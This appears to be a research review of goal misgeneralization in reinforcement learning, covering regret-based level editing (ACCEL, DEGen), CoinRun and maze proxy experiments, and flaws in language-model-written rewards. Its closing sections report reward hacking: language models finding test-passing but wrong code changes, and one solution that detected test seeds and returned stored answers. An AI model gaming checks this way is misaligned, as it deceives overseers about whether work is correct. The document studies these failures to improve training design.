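Parker-Holder and colleagues were studying skill, and editing levels worked well for training it. After 10,000 updates, agents trained with ACCEL solved an average of 79% of hand-designed test mazes. When the researchers replaced the edited levels with the same number of new random ones, the figure fell to 58%. They also trained an editor to look for high estimated regret, but agents trained with it solved 74%, so ACCEL's random edits did at least as well.

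The history of one maze suggests why editing helps. The researchers saved copies of the agent at four points in training and tested them on successive generations of the maze. All four could solve generation 27, but only the two most trained copies did well on generation 63. Each edit changed the maze only slightly, and the search kept the versions that the current agent found hard. Many small changes led to a maze that would have been far too difficult for the agent at the start.

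### Four edit distributions

Parker-Holder and colleagues didn't test whether editing can break a proxy, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. They compared four edit distributions in their three maze games, using three types of elementary change. In Cheese in the Corner, these are:

- A *preserving* change adds or removes a wall, or moves the mouse. It leaves the cheese where it is.
- A *biased* change moves the cheese to a random open cell with probability α and puts it in the corner otherwise. As before, α is the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution.
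- An *unrestricted* change always moves the cheese to a random open cell.

Each edit distribution makes 12 changes to a level:

- **Identity** makes 12 preserving changes. This is the version of ACCEL in the main experiments.
- **Constant** makes 11 preserving changes and then one biased change.
- **Binomial** chooses each of the 12 changes separately, making it biased with probability 1/12 and preserving otherwise.
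- **Unrestricted** makes 11 preserving changes and then one unrestricted change.

The chance that an edited level is distinguishing follows from these rules. It depends on the *parent*, the level that ACCEL edited.

| Edit distribution | Chance if the parent is distinguishing | Chance if the parent is non-distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | α | α |
| Binomial | about 0.35 + 0.65α | about 0.65α |
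| Unrestricted | near 1 (one half in Keys and Chests) | near 1 (one half in Keys and Chests) |

The 0.35 is the chance that all 12 binomial changes are preserving, (11/12)^12, in which case the edited level keeps its parent's type. Otherwise, the last biased change determines where the cheese goes, regardless of the parent. In Keys and Chests, the unrestricted figure is one half because the edit is equally likely to give the level 10 keys and 3 chests or the reverse.

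These figures are slightly idealized. They count every maze with the cheese away from the corner as distinguishing, although a new wall can seal the cheese off and a random move can put it back in the corner.

At α = 0, the generator produces only non-distinguishing levels, and the first three edit distributions can't turn them into distinguishing ones. Only unrestricted edits can. In the experiments, ACCEL with unrestricted edits filled its store with distinguishing levels at every α, and could prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. This worked whether ACCEL calculated regret exactly or estimated it from the agent's best return.

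The other results also matched the table. Constant edits did worse than identity edits, and binomial edits fell in between. In Keys and Chests, binomial edits did as badly as identity edits when ACCEL used estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't run constant edits in every combination of game and estimate.

The success at α = 0 is strong evidence that editing can find levels the generator never draws. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues had included moving the cheese among the unrestricted edits, so the search didn't have to discover that change. These edits amount to a second generator that does vary the cheese's position. The researchers describe this version as a baseline for cases where someone can design the edits to explore the space independently of the training distribution.

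### How a few rare levels multiply

At an α of 1 in 100,000, identity edits can't turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, but ACCEL can still copy any distinguishing levels that the generator supplies. In the cheese games, the generator supplies only about 16 of these per run, out of about 1.56 million new mazes (roughly 6,100 rounds of 256). Walls will probably seal off the cheese in one or two of the 16.

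Replay without editing runs about two rounds of new levels for each round of training, while ACCEL runs one, so replay should receive about 31 of these rare mazes. It still tended to be less robust than ACCEL with exact regret. ACCEL's advantage therefore came from its ability to make more rare mazes, rather than from receiving more of them.

Suppose ACCEL replays every distinguishing maze once per round and keeps all the edited copies. With identity edits, each distinguishing maze produces another, so their number doubles every round, and a single maze grows to fill the 4,096-maze store in 12 rounds. With binomial edits at this α, each maze produces about 0.35 distinguishing copies on average, so their number grows by about 35% per round and the store fills in about 28 rounds. With constant edits, almost every copy has its cheese back in the corner, so the number of distinguishing mazes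 hardly grows.

The actual growth is slower and less regular, because each training round uses only 256 levels and regret falls as the agent improves. But a run has thousands of rounds, so even much slower growth could make one unusual maze a large part of the training.

Some edits also turn ordinary mazes into distinguishing ones. ACCEL edits about 1.56 million levels per run. If nearly all the parents have the cheese in the corner, constant edits would produce about 16 distinguishing mazes, binomial edits about 10, and identity edits none. Identity edits still did best of the three, which suggests that when distinguishing mazes are this rare, keeping a useful feature once it has appeared matters more than slightly raising the chance of creating it. Unrestricted edits would produce about 1.5 million distinguishing mazes, so they depend little on inheritance.

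Copying limits variety because identity edits never move the cheese, so every copy has it in the same cell as the original maze. If the generator supplies 16 unusual mazes, the store can contain at most 16 of the 168 cheese positions outside the corner. Parker-Holder and colleagues noticed a similar loss of variety in a game with lava. When they used a smaller store and added no new random levels, a larger share of the top-scoring levels descended from ten ancestors, and the agents did worse on test levels. According to Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, one known limit of regret-based search is that high-regret levels need not be diverse.

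Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 mazes that differed only in the cheese's position, and found that some agents had blind spots. They didn't check whether the blind spots matched positions missing from the store. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust even at 1 in 100,000, so its agents must have generalized to cheese positions they had rarely or never seen.

Copying also requires at least one example, and a run may never get one even if the generator can produce it. At an α of 1 in 10 million, a run with the same number of new mazes would get 0.16 distinguishing ones on average. About 86% of runs would get none, and in those runs identity edits would help no more than they do at α = 0.

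### When regret gives the search no direction

Parker-Holder and colleagues say ACCEL's key assumption is that regret varies smoothly across the parameter space. If the agent has high regret on one level, it should also have high regret on levels that differ by a few edits, so the search can find a group of useful levels near the first one.

The proxy goal of reaching the top-left corner divides mazes into those with the cheese in that corner and those with it elsewhere. A mouse that always takes a shortest route to the corner has zero regret on every maze in the first group. Editing the walls doesn't change this, so no maze edited this way scores higher than its parent, and regret can't guide the search.

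In an open 13 × 13 maze, suppose the mouse starts in the bottom-right corner, runs up the left-hand side to the top-left corner and stays there. Its regret is 0 if the cheese is in that corner, but if the cheese is one cell to the right, the mouse earns nothing. The cheese is then 23 steps from the start, so the best policy earns 0.999^22, or about 0.98, at the discount Abdel Sadek and colleagues use. Moving the cheese one cell therefore raises the regret from 0 to about 0.98. In most such mazes, changing a few walls will still leave the regret high.

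Regret therefore varies fairly smoothly among the mazes with displaced cheese, and identity edits can produce more of them once one is in the store. But regret does not rise gradually from the ordinary mazes to these, so the search has no benefit to detect until the cheese is displaced by chance.

An imperfect mouse has some regret on those ordinary mazes, so the search favors more difficult wall layouts and longer routes, as it did in Parker-Holder and colleagues' experiments, but nothing in this process favors moving the cheese.

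A lack of direction isn't always a serious problem, though. An editor written by someone who doesn't know about the proxy could treat every part of the maze alike, picking one of 171 items at random for each change: the 169 cells, the mouse's starting position or the cheese's position. With 12 changes per edit, the chance of moving the cheese at least once is about 7%, so 1.56 million edited levels would include more than 100,000 with the cheese away from the corner. An accurate estimate of regret would then show which of them were worth keeping.

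Level editing is less likely to produce a level that breaks the proxy if several things must change together. Suppose two particular items must both change. The same editor would change both in about 0.4% of its edits, which still gives more than 6,000 levels per run. But if each item must also take one exact value out of 169, the expected number falls to about 0.2, so most runs would never produce such a level. If a level with only one of the two changes has zero regret, its regret gives no basis for keeping it for further editing.

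Keys and Chests lies somewhere between these cases. An ordinary editor for this game might add or remove one object at a time, so getting from 3 keys and 10 chests to 10 keys and 3 chests would take 14 changes. The level has no surplus keys until at least eight of them are done, so before then an agent that collects every key loses little, except by collecting keys too early. The unrestricted edit switches directly between the two combinations, but whoever wrote it had to know that the ratio of keys to chests mattered. In Cheese in the Corner, the unrestricted edit only requires someone to let the cheese move, so its success there is better evidence of what an uninformed editor could do.

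ACCEL may discard a distinguishing level that an edit produces if it estimates regret from the agent's best return. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse gets 128 steps when it first plays a new maze, which is enough for only one failed attempt. Unrestricted edits probably overcame this by producing so many distinguishing mazes that the mouse found the cheese by accident in some.

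### When levels get larger

The maze experiments used small grids, where random sampling can cover many possibilities. Mead and colleagues studied the effect of increasing grid size in their game with a key and a locked door. The mazes that teach the agent to use the key are those where the door blocks every route to the goal and the agent can reach the key first.

These mazes are rare because several objects have to be in the right places. If the door has to occupy one particular cell, random placement puts it there 1 time in 169 on a 13 × 13 grid and 1 time in 441 on a 21 × 21 grid, before counting the conditions on the walls and the key. Mead and colleagues also say the door creates a sudden jump in difficulty, unlike the gradual changes in the standard mazes.

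Their method, *DEGen*, trains a network to design levels instead of sampling or editing them. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 square in front of it, so DEGen builds the maze as the agent explores:

1. The maze starts out blank.
2. When unfilled cells come into view, the designer chooses what to put in each, such as a wall, an empty space, the goal, the key or the door.
3. The agent takes its next action.
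4. The designer earns reward according to the estimated regret on the steps that follow its choices.

Earlier learned level designers built the whole maze in advance and received one reward at the end, which made it hard to determine which choices had helped. They also placed objects that the agent never saw. DEGen gives more frequent feedback and avoids wasting choices on parts of the maze the agent doesn't see.

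Mead and colleagues trained agents on mazes of three sizes and tested them on the same hand-designed mazes, all of which required the key. All three methods used the paper's new estimate of regret.

| Size of training mazes | Replay | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

At the smallest size, the three methods were fairly close, and domain randomization solved 52%. At the largest size, DEGen solved almost twice as many mazes as replay. ACCEL's results fell fastest, so editing existing levels did not prevent the decline as the number of possible levels grew.

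Two differences in training make the table harder to interpret. The agents on the larger grids trained for half as many updates, which may explain some of the decline. DEGen also took nearly 26 hours per run on the smaller grid, compared with about 7 for replay and 6 for ACCEL. Replay might have done better on the large grids with four times as much training, although the extra training wouldn't necessarily make up for the shortage of useful levels.

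A learned level designer doesn't guarantee a better search. On the 13 × 13 key mazes, agents trained with a designer that built each maze in advance solved 8% of the test mazes, far below domain randomization. DEGen did no better than domain randomization when it used either of two older estimates of regret. Mead and colleagues also tested PAIRED, which estimates regret by comparing two agents. It did extremely poorly on the key mazes, probably because neither agent had learned to use the key, so their scores didn't differ on the mazes that required it.

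The type of edit matters too. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent has to push every box onto a storage location, and most random levels are impossible. One of ACCEL's edits adds or removes a box and a storage location together, which lets the difficulty increase gradually. This edit relies on useful knowledge about Sokoban, because adding boxes and storage locations separately would have produced many more unsolvable puzzles. With a suitable estimate of regret, ACCEL's agents solved 51% of the test puzzles, compared with 49% for DEGen, 36% for replay and none for domain randomization.

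These are tests of skill, and larger levels can make proxies easier to expose. If the cheese can be in any cell, a larger maze has more cells outside the corner, so levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal become slightly more common. Larger levels make a proxy harder to expose when breaking it requires a rare combination of features, as with the key and door.

DEGen might find such combinations more efficiently, but nobody seems to have tested it against a proxy goal. Its main advantage also depends on the agent seeing only part of the maze. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games, the agent sees the whole maze from the start, so DEGen would have to build all of it before the first move. And the designer could place the goal away from a corner only if its programmers allowed that choice.

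### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would combine α = 0 with an editor whose author didn't know the proxy. One group could write an editor that changes every parameter of a game, and another could then choose a feature for the training generator to hold fixed. If ACCEL still prevented the failure, that would be much better evidence for uninformed search than a success with an edit designed to create distinguishing levels. The researchers should record how many distinguishing levels the editor produces and how many enter the store, because either the edits or the regret estimate could cause ACCEL to fail.

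Researchers could then make the proxy harder to break by requiring two, three or more changes at once, and repeat the test on larger levels. If the time to the first distinguishing level grew as fast as it does for random edits without selection, regret would not be usefully guiding the search. If it grew much more slowly, the search would be finding intermediate levels that lead towards one. A comparison with DEGen would need to give each method the same computing time and the same number of updates.

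A simpler check would be to list which parameters the editors in existing training environments can change. This could be done by reading code, without training any agents, and would show how often an editor cannot change the features that the generator holds fixed.

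## How much variation is needed to break a proxy

A generator can sometimes break a proxy by producing a few training levels that separate it from the true goal, even if those levels cover only a small part of what the agent will meet in deployment. In one CoinRun experiment, agents that had seen coins only near the right-hand end learned to collect coins anywhere. In mazes, though, agents that had seen cheese only near one corner often ignored it elsewhere.

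Some experiments limited the *share* of training levels in which the coin or cheese could leave its usual place. Others limited the *range*, meaning how far from that place it could be. For example, a generator that puts the coin anywhere in 2% of levels has a small share and a full range, while one that always puts the cheese within a few cells of the corner has a large share and a narrow range.

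### A small share of random coins

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with a different percentage of levels that had the coin in a random spot. They tested the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and measured how often each one reached the end without the coin. To check the agents' skill, they also measured how often each one died or got stuck on the kind of level it had trained on. Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels made agents miss it far less often, and higher percentages reduced misses further.

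With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. An agent that runs right would have been penalized on even fewer, because it often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues, for example, got 59% of randomly placed coins. At that rate, an agent that runs right would miss the coin on only about 800 of the 2,000 levels. Its average return would be less than 1% below that of an agent that never missed, but that difference was enough to change what the agents learned.

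However, the coins in those 2,000 levels could be in any reachable spot, so the experiment shows that corrective levels can be rare, but not that a designer can leave out most coin positions.

### Coins in the last fifth of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions in CoinRun. They randomized the coin's horizontal position between a starting point and the end of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. A starting point of 80% would give three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%, so about two-thirds of the coins would be short of the end. They trained agents with different starting points and tested them on narrower and wider ranges, averaging the results over 10 random seeds with 1,000 episodes each.

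Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level usually ignored coins in the middle. They earned almost the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible, so they had collected coins only by accident. But agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

This is the strongest evidence that a generator can leave out most of the levels found in deployment, but it may not apply to other agents. Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm from Langosco and colleagues, gave their network a memory, and trained it on about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many.

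Shah and colleagues found something similar when they varied the length of training episodes. In their game, played on a 14 × 14 grid, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples did well in 25-step episodes. Agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests even after most of the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost identically to those trained on 200 steps, so the training episodes didn't need to be as long as the test episodes.

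### Cheese near the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in the Maze game with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner. They varied the region's size from 1 to 16 and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. Even a small region breaks the simplest form of the proxy on most levels, as the table shows for a 13 × 13 maze where the cheese is equally likely to be in each cell of the region.

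| Side of the region | Share of the maze it covers | Levels with the cheese outside the corner cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 75% |
| 5 | 15% | 96% |
| 9 | 48% | 99% |
| 13 | 100% | 99.4% |

With a side of 5, a mouse that goes to the corner cell and stays there misses the cheese 96% of the time, so training should soon eliminate that policy. But a mouse that heads for the corner and looks for cheese once it gets close would find it on every training level, and might still ignore cheese on the other side of the maze. A narrow range can therefore break one proxy and leave a slightly more complicated one in place.

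In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 cells. They used about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so the network had learned more than a route to the corner.

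The mouse's choice depended on where the cheese was. A statistical model correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes from three measurements: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Only the steps would matter if the mouse were simply weighing the cheese against the length of the walk, so it seems to have been drawn to cheese that looked close, even if walls made the route long.

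In an online discussion of this kind of agent, a user called monte m mapped how often the mouse found the cheese at different distances from the corner. The mouse always found it inside the 5 × 5 training region and found it less often outside, although the decline was not linear.

The network could detect cheese outside the region, but didn't always act on it. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity of these channels with their activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at the fork changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. When the substituted activity corresponded to cheese far from the training region, the mouse could still ignore it.

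A related project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined channels in the last convolutional layer, many of which indicate a direction to move. Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often leads to the top-right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Together, the two studies suggest that the network learned to recognize cheese across the maze but learned to turn that information into a route mainly when the cheese was near the corner.

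### A narrow range in a small share of levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined both limits in Cheese in the Corner. Most training levels had the cheese in the top-left corner, and the rest had it at a random place within a c × c region around that corner. The cheese is always in the corner when c = 1 and can be anywhere in the maze when c = 13. The team varied c and tested every agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

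Domain randomization did badly at every value of c. The small share of distinguishing levels may explain this better than the narrow range of cheese positions, because in this game domain randomization needs about 10% distinguishing levels even when the cheese can be anywhere.

Regret-based methods increased the share of levels with displaced cheese, and in some cases this prevented goal misgeneralization. Neither replay nor ACCEL's usual edits can put the cheese in a new position, so for any c below 13 the agents must have generalized from cheese near the corner to cheese in places where they had never seen it. Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee this generalization, because the adversary had no access to levels with the cheese outside the region.

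Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found cases where the regret-based methods failed. Searching for high regret can make useful levels more common, but how the agent generalizes from them to other positions still depends on the network and its training.

### Why the results differ

The share of training levels with a displaced coin or cheese is a poor predictor of whether training will break a proxy. Langosco and colleagues needed to displace the coin in only 2% of CoinRun levels, while in Maze, placing the cheese within a region of side 5 would displace it in about 96% of levels and still leave a location proxy.

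How much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy also matters. Suppose a mouse starts in the bottom-right corner of an open 13 × 13 maze, and the cheese is four cells to the right of the top-left corner and four cells below it. The shortest route to the cheese takes 16 steps, and going to the top-left corner first takes 32. At a discount of 0.999 per step, the direct route earns about 0.985 and the detour about 0.969, a difference of less than 2%. A mouse that stays in the top-left corner earns nothing. This level therefore strongly discourages staying in that corner but only weakly discourages going there first.

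In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin and waits at the end of the level gets no reward, even if the coin was close to the end. An agent can therefore lose a lot of reward by ignoring a coin in the last fifth of the level.

The agent's view also differs between the two games. In CoinRun, the view follows the character, so a coin just ahead looks much the same near the start of a level as near the end. In Maze, the agent sees the whole maze at once, so cheese in a new cell appears in a part of the image where it never appeared during training. This may be why agents generalized more easily in CoinRun, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

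A proxy is also harder to break if it is easier to see than the true goal. In CoinRun, the wall at the end is much larger than the coin. When Langosco and colleagues compared 950 images with and without a visible coin, the coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates of future reward. The agents had been trained with the coin always at the end, so they did not need to detect it.

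The Cheese on a Dish experiment is the clearest test of visibility. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the dish in either one or six observation channels, and domain randomization failed much more often with six. The mazes, rewards and share of distinguishing levels were the same in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from the generator alone.

One likely reason is that the extra channels speed up learning about the dish. Each channel has its own weights, so if a training step changes all six sets by the same amount, the network's response to the dish changes about six times as much as it would with one channel. The network may then learn to seek the dish long before it learns much about the cheese.

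The regret-based methods were much less sensitive to the extra channels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the adversary can still detect high regret with these channels present, though the channels may affect how the agent responds to the levels the adversary selects.

The timing of the corrective levels could matter too. Brown and Young connect the way early preferences hold back new ones to *gradient starvation*, in which a network that already relies on one feature learns less about others. By analogy, a few levels with displaced cheese might help more at the start of training than after the mouse has learned to go to the corner, although their experiments didn't test this.

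### Positions the agent still misses

An agent can have a high average return without having learned to find the cheese everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped their results on the 122 mazes that differed only in the cheese's position. For each training method and each share of distinguishing levels, they took the agent from the first of eight training runs and colored each cell of the maze by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

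The maps showed that agents found the cheese in gradually more places when they were trained with more advanced methods or a larger share of distinguishing levels. But some agents had blind spots, cells where they did badly even though they could find cheese elsewhere. The maps cover only one agent per setting and one arrangement of walls, so they can't show how common a particular blind spot is.

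Blind spots are easy to miss in an average, since an agent that fails at 6 of the 122 positions still succeeds at 95% of them. The main tests used 256 random mazes, each with its own walls, or about 1.5 mazes for each cell of the grid. That is enough to measure overall performance but not to find a single cell where an agent reliably fails.

Training can't penalize an agent for missing cheese where the generator never places it. If the cheese appears only in the top-left 5 × 5 region, the zero-regret proof still allows a mouse that finds cheese there but runs to the corner whenever the cheese is elsewhere. The regret-based agents that found cheese outside the region did so because of the network's inductive bias, since no training level had rewarded them for it.

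An agent can also fail in situations only slightly different from its training. Shah and colleagues tested the language model Gopher on evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, where it had to ask the user for the value of each unknown. They used no reinforcement learning, only ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked unnecessary questions, such as what the value of 6 was, as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

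A test with one or three unknowns would have suggested that the model had learned the task. Only an expression with no unknowns could show whether it had learned to ask for missing values or just to ask something before answering. Similarly, placing the cheese in a few new cells may show that a mouse no longer goes straight to the corner, but not that it will find the cheese in every other cell.

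### Testing share and range separately

The existing experiments don't give designers a rule because they used different games, networks, learning algorithms and numbers of levels. A better experiment would train agents on one maze game, varying only the share of levels with displaced cheese and the range of positions the cheese can take, and would test every combination of several shares and ranges. If a small share with a full range worked better than a large share with a narrow one, designers should make the cheese's position more varied before making displaced cheese more common.

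The arrangement of the positions also needs testing. One group of agents could train with the cheese in a 5 × 5 block beside the corner, and another with it in 25 cells scattered across the maze. If the second group did much better on the remaining cells, a designer could cover a large space with a few well-separated examples. Researchers should map the results for every cell and training run, because an average could hide positions where some agents fail.

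Repeating the experiment with different penalties for visiting the corner and different sizes of the cheese picture would show how much the required variation depends on the reward and the observations. Shah and colleagues propose a broader study that would vary features held fixed in training and measure what fraction of them cause goal misgeneralization. That would show how often a missing kind of variation matters, including in games that researchers didn't build to produce a particular proxy.

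## Whether code-writing generators produce the right levels with the right reward

A language model that writes environments as code could put CoinRun's coin anywhere, but the levels it writes depend on its instructions, the examples in its prompt and any filter that selects proposals. In OMNI-EPIC, the instructions and the filter tend to discourage the small changes that break proxy goals. The code must also reward the right behavior on those levels, and some of OMNI-EPIC's published programs fail to reward the right behavior.

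### What the interestingness filter would drop

The filter comes from an earlier system, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which was meant to keep agents learning new skills. The researchers worried that an agent might rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations forever, so they asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting and multiplied the sampling weight of the boring ones by 0.001. One experiment added 90 boring tasks to 15 interesting ones from a crafting game. The boring tasks only changed a number, such as how many pieces of wood to collect. If an agent were learning equally fast on all 105 tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of its training without the filter and 0.6% with it.

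The filter makes sense for building skills, and OMNI's agents learned better with it. But changing a number can break a proxy. In Keys and Chests, swapping the numbers of keys and chests reveals that the agent learned to collect keys.

OMNI-EPIC discards the tasks it rejects, including those that Faldor and colleagues consider uninteresting because they change positions only slightly. But an agent that has learned to kick a ball towards one spot instead of towards the goal needs those tasks.

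Under the filter's prompt, a task is interesting if it meets any one of five criteria: it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, hard enough for the robot's current skills, or useful to people. Suppose OMNI-EPIC's archive already contains a task, marked as learned, in which the robot crosses an obstacle course and touches a coin at the far end. The verdicts below are inferences from the prompt, since nobody seems to have tested the filter on such proposals.

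| Proposed task | Likely verdict | Would it penalize running to the end? |
|---|---|---|
| The same course with the coin halfway along | Drop | Yes, if the robot misses the coin |
| The same course with the coin in a random place on each attempt | Could go either way | Yes, whenever the robot misses the coin |
| A course with moving platforms and the coin at the end | Keep | No |
| A course over lava with the coin at the end | Keep | No |
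| Touch the coin at the end, then return to the start | Keep | Only if the robot stays there |

The filter would probably drop the first proposal as too easy, because the archive records the original task as learned and a coin halfway along only makes the trip shorter. A robot that runs to the end might fail the new task every time, but the filter receives only task descriptions and code, which don't show what the robot has learned to do.

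The prompt used to propose tasks may matter more than the filter, which rejected only 1 of 23 tasks in the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail. That prompt already calls for novel or useful tasks. It also calls for specific object positions relative to the robot, which encourages fixed layouts, and it rules out mazes, so OMNI-EPIC shouldn't propose a cheese maze.

The language model often randomized positions. In one task, the robot has to retrieve a ball from a random place 10 to 20 meters away. In others, it has to push a cube into a target zone, and both are placed randomly. A program that varies the target's position like this doesn't create a location proxy. The model may have learned to do this partly from its examples, so the people who choose the examples may influence what it varies. In one example, the robot crosses lava by boat to reach a target zone that moves from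 side to side but is always on the far platform, so "reach the zone" and "get to the far side" still largely coincide.

### Separate agents and separate rewards

Suppose OMNI-EPIC does write the task with the coin halfway along. It then trains a copy of an earlier policy on the new task. The copy might learn to run halfway and stop, while the original policy still runs to the end. Both would do well on their own tasks without having to learn to look for the coin.

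This happens because OMNI-EPIC trains a specialist for each task. Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that the specialists generalize across tasks, and they suggest that future work train a single policy on all the tasks. With specialists, only variation within a task, such as the cube's random position, can stop a policy from relying on a location proxy.

A single policy might not be enough either, because OMNI-EPIC also writes a new reward function for each task. Faldor and colleagues describe a world with a ball and a moving target, where one function could reward the robot for hitting the target and another could penalize it for touching the target. Similarly, a new coin task could reward the robot for reaching the end of the course and treat the coin as an obstacle.

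If R_θ is the reward that comes with level θ, training on that level supports the true goal R only if

arg max V^R_θ(π; θ) ⊆ arg max V^R(π; θ).

Every policy that is optimal under the level's own reward must also be optimal for the true goal. To also break the proxy, the level must penalize some policy that is optimal for the proxy. A generator that changes the reward with every level can easily meet the second condition without meeting the first.

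DiCode, the system in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, avoids most of these problems. It trains one policy on all its levels and always spends 20% of training in the ordinary game of Craftax. Standard code checks whether the agent has reached each level's goal, and the bonus for reaching it is at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game. The language model therefore has much less opportunity to write a faulty reward.

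### When the reward is wrong where it matters

Faulty rewards are also a problem outside language models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favors the true goal on levels that distinguish it from a proxy goal, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

Suppose a programmer lets the cheese move around the maze but forgets to update the reward, which still checks whether the mouse is in the top-left cell. The mistake has no effect while the cheese is in that corner, so testing on ordinary levels won't reveal it. Once the cheese moves, a mouse earns the full reward for running to the corner and nothing for reaching the cheese. Regret-based training would then find high regret for a mouse that seeks cheese and train it to run to the corner, and a better search for high regret would only speed this up.

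A small error in the reward does limited damage. Let R′ be the reward in the code, and suppose that every policy's return on every level differs between R and R′ by at most η (eta). Then

G^R(π; θ) ≤ G^R′(π; θ) + 2η.

The error can make the best possible return look up to η too low and the agent's return look up to η too high, so regret can look up to 2η lower than it is. This weakens the guarantee in Theorem 2 from ε to ε + 2η. In the maze with the forgotten update, η can be about 0.9, which makes the guarantee useless.

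Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on the rare levels that distinguish it from a proxy goal, and encourage safe behavior there. They didn't need this in their own experiments because they wrote the rewards for three simple games and knew which levels would expose the proxies.

### Faults in model-written rewards

OMNI-EPIC's published code contains a mistake much like the one in the maze. In two tasks from a run with real training, the robot must push a cube into a target zone, both placed at random. The first task's code correctly measures the distance from the cube to the zone. In the second, a variable named for that distance holds the distance from the robot to the zone. The success check makes the same mistake, so the robot can collect the bonus for reaching the zone and pass the check by driving there without the cube. The positions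 vary widely, as they should, but the second program rewards the wrong goal.

Another fault in the first program is that it rewards the robot for delaying success. The robot earns 1 point for every time step it stays on the platform and 10 points when the cube reaches the zone, which ends the episode. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.997 per step, so 11 more steps on the platform are worth more than the 10-point bonus. A robot that maximized this reward would keep the cube just outside the zone for as long as possible. Another prompt in the same paper warns the language model against this combination, so Faldor and colleagues evidently knew about the problem.

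Fifty people watched videos of robots attempting OMNI-EPIC's tasks and judged whether the robots had succeeded. Their answers agreed with OMNI-EPIC's automated success checks 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the reward functions, which are separate code, or show whether the checks were usually too lenient or too strict. It also dates from 2024, when OMNI-EPIC used Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Errors in the checks can accumulate, because a task wrongly marked as completed enters the archive as learned, and OMNI-EPIC may then build harder tasks on it.

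More recent systems produce working code more reliably. In *Octax*, from 2025, a compiler reports errors to the language model until its game code works. Agents did worse on the games meant to be harder. *Agent World Model* reports success rates of 87% to 88% for each of the stages that create a database, fill it with sample data and write the environment's code. Its developers accepted up to 10% errors at each stage to save money. These figures mainly show that the code runs, and the program with the wrong cube distance would presumably run too.

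Agent World Model decides rewards by comparing the database before and after the agent acts, then giving this evidence and a record of the agent's actions to a language model, which makes the final judgment. Its developers consider this more reliable than code alone, which can misjudge an attempt if a tool times out or an update is incomplete. The model can also return "environment error", so the system can recognize some failures that aren't the agent's fault.

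*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives reason for caution about both tests and judges. It examined tasks that reward an agent when its changes to a program pass a set of tests. In a sample of 49 tasks from a well-known benchmark, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 found passing changes that behaved differently from the reference solution in 22% of tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 58%. A reward that seems adequate for one agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

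The faults also affected data already used to train an agent. Rajan checked 873 solutions to exercises made by inserting bugs into real software. All had passed their tests, but a language model judged 6.9% of them wrong, with a range of 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the reviews. One solution recognized the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. No person labeled the solutions judged wrong, but the system had first run each one and found that it differed from the reference on a case described in the task.

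Rajan also had a language model judge whether newly written tests would block known wrong solutions. Of the model's verdicts that a test would work, 61 could be checked by running the code, and 30 of those were wrong. Asking a second language model to judge a level is therefore a poor substitute for running the level with a policy that pursues the true goal.

### Asking for small changes

Supporters of code-writing generators can reply that most of these problems come from OMNI-EPIC's design. A different system could keep the reward fixed, ask the language model for small changes to each level, and choose levels by regret instead of interestingness. Language models have also improved a lot since 2024. In DiCode, the agent's average return was 44.4 with a language model of 30 billion parameters, 45.9 with one of 80 billion, and 48.6 with one of 235 billion.

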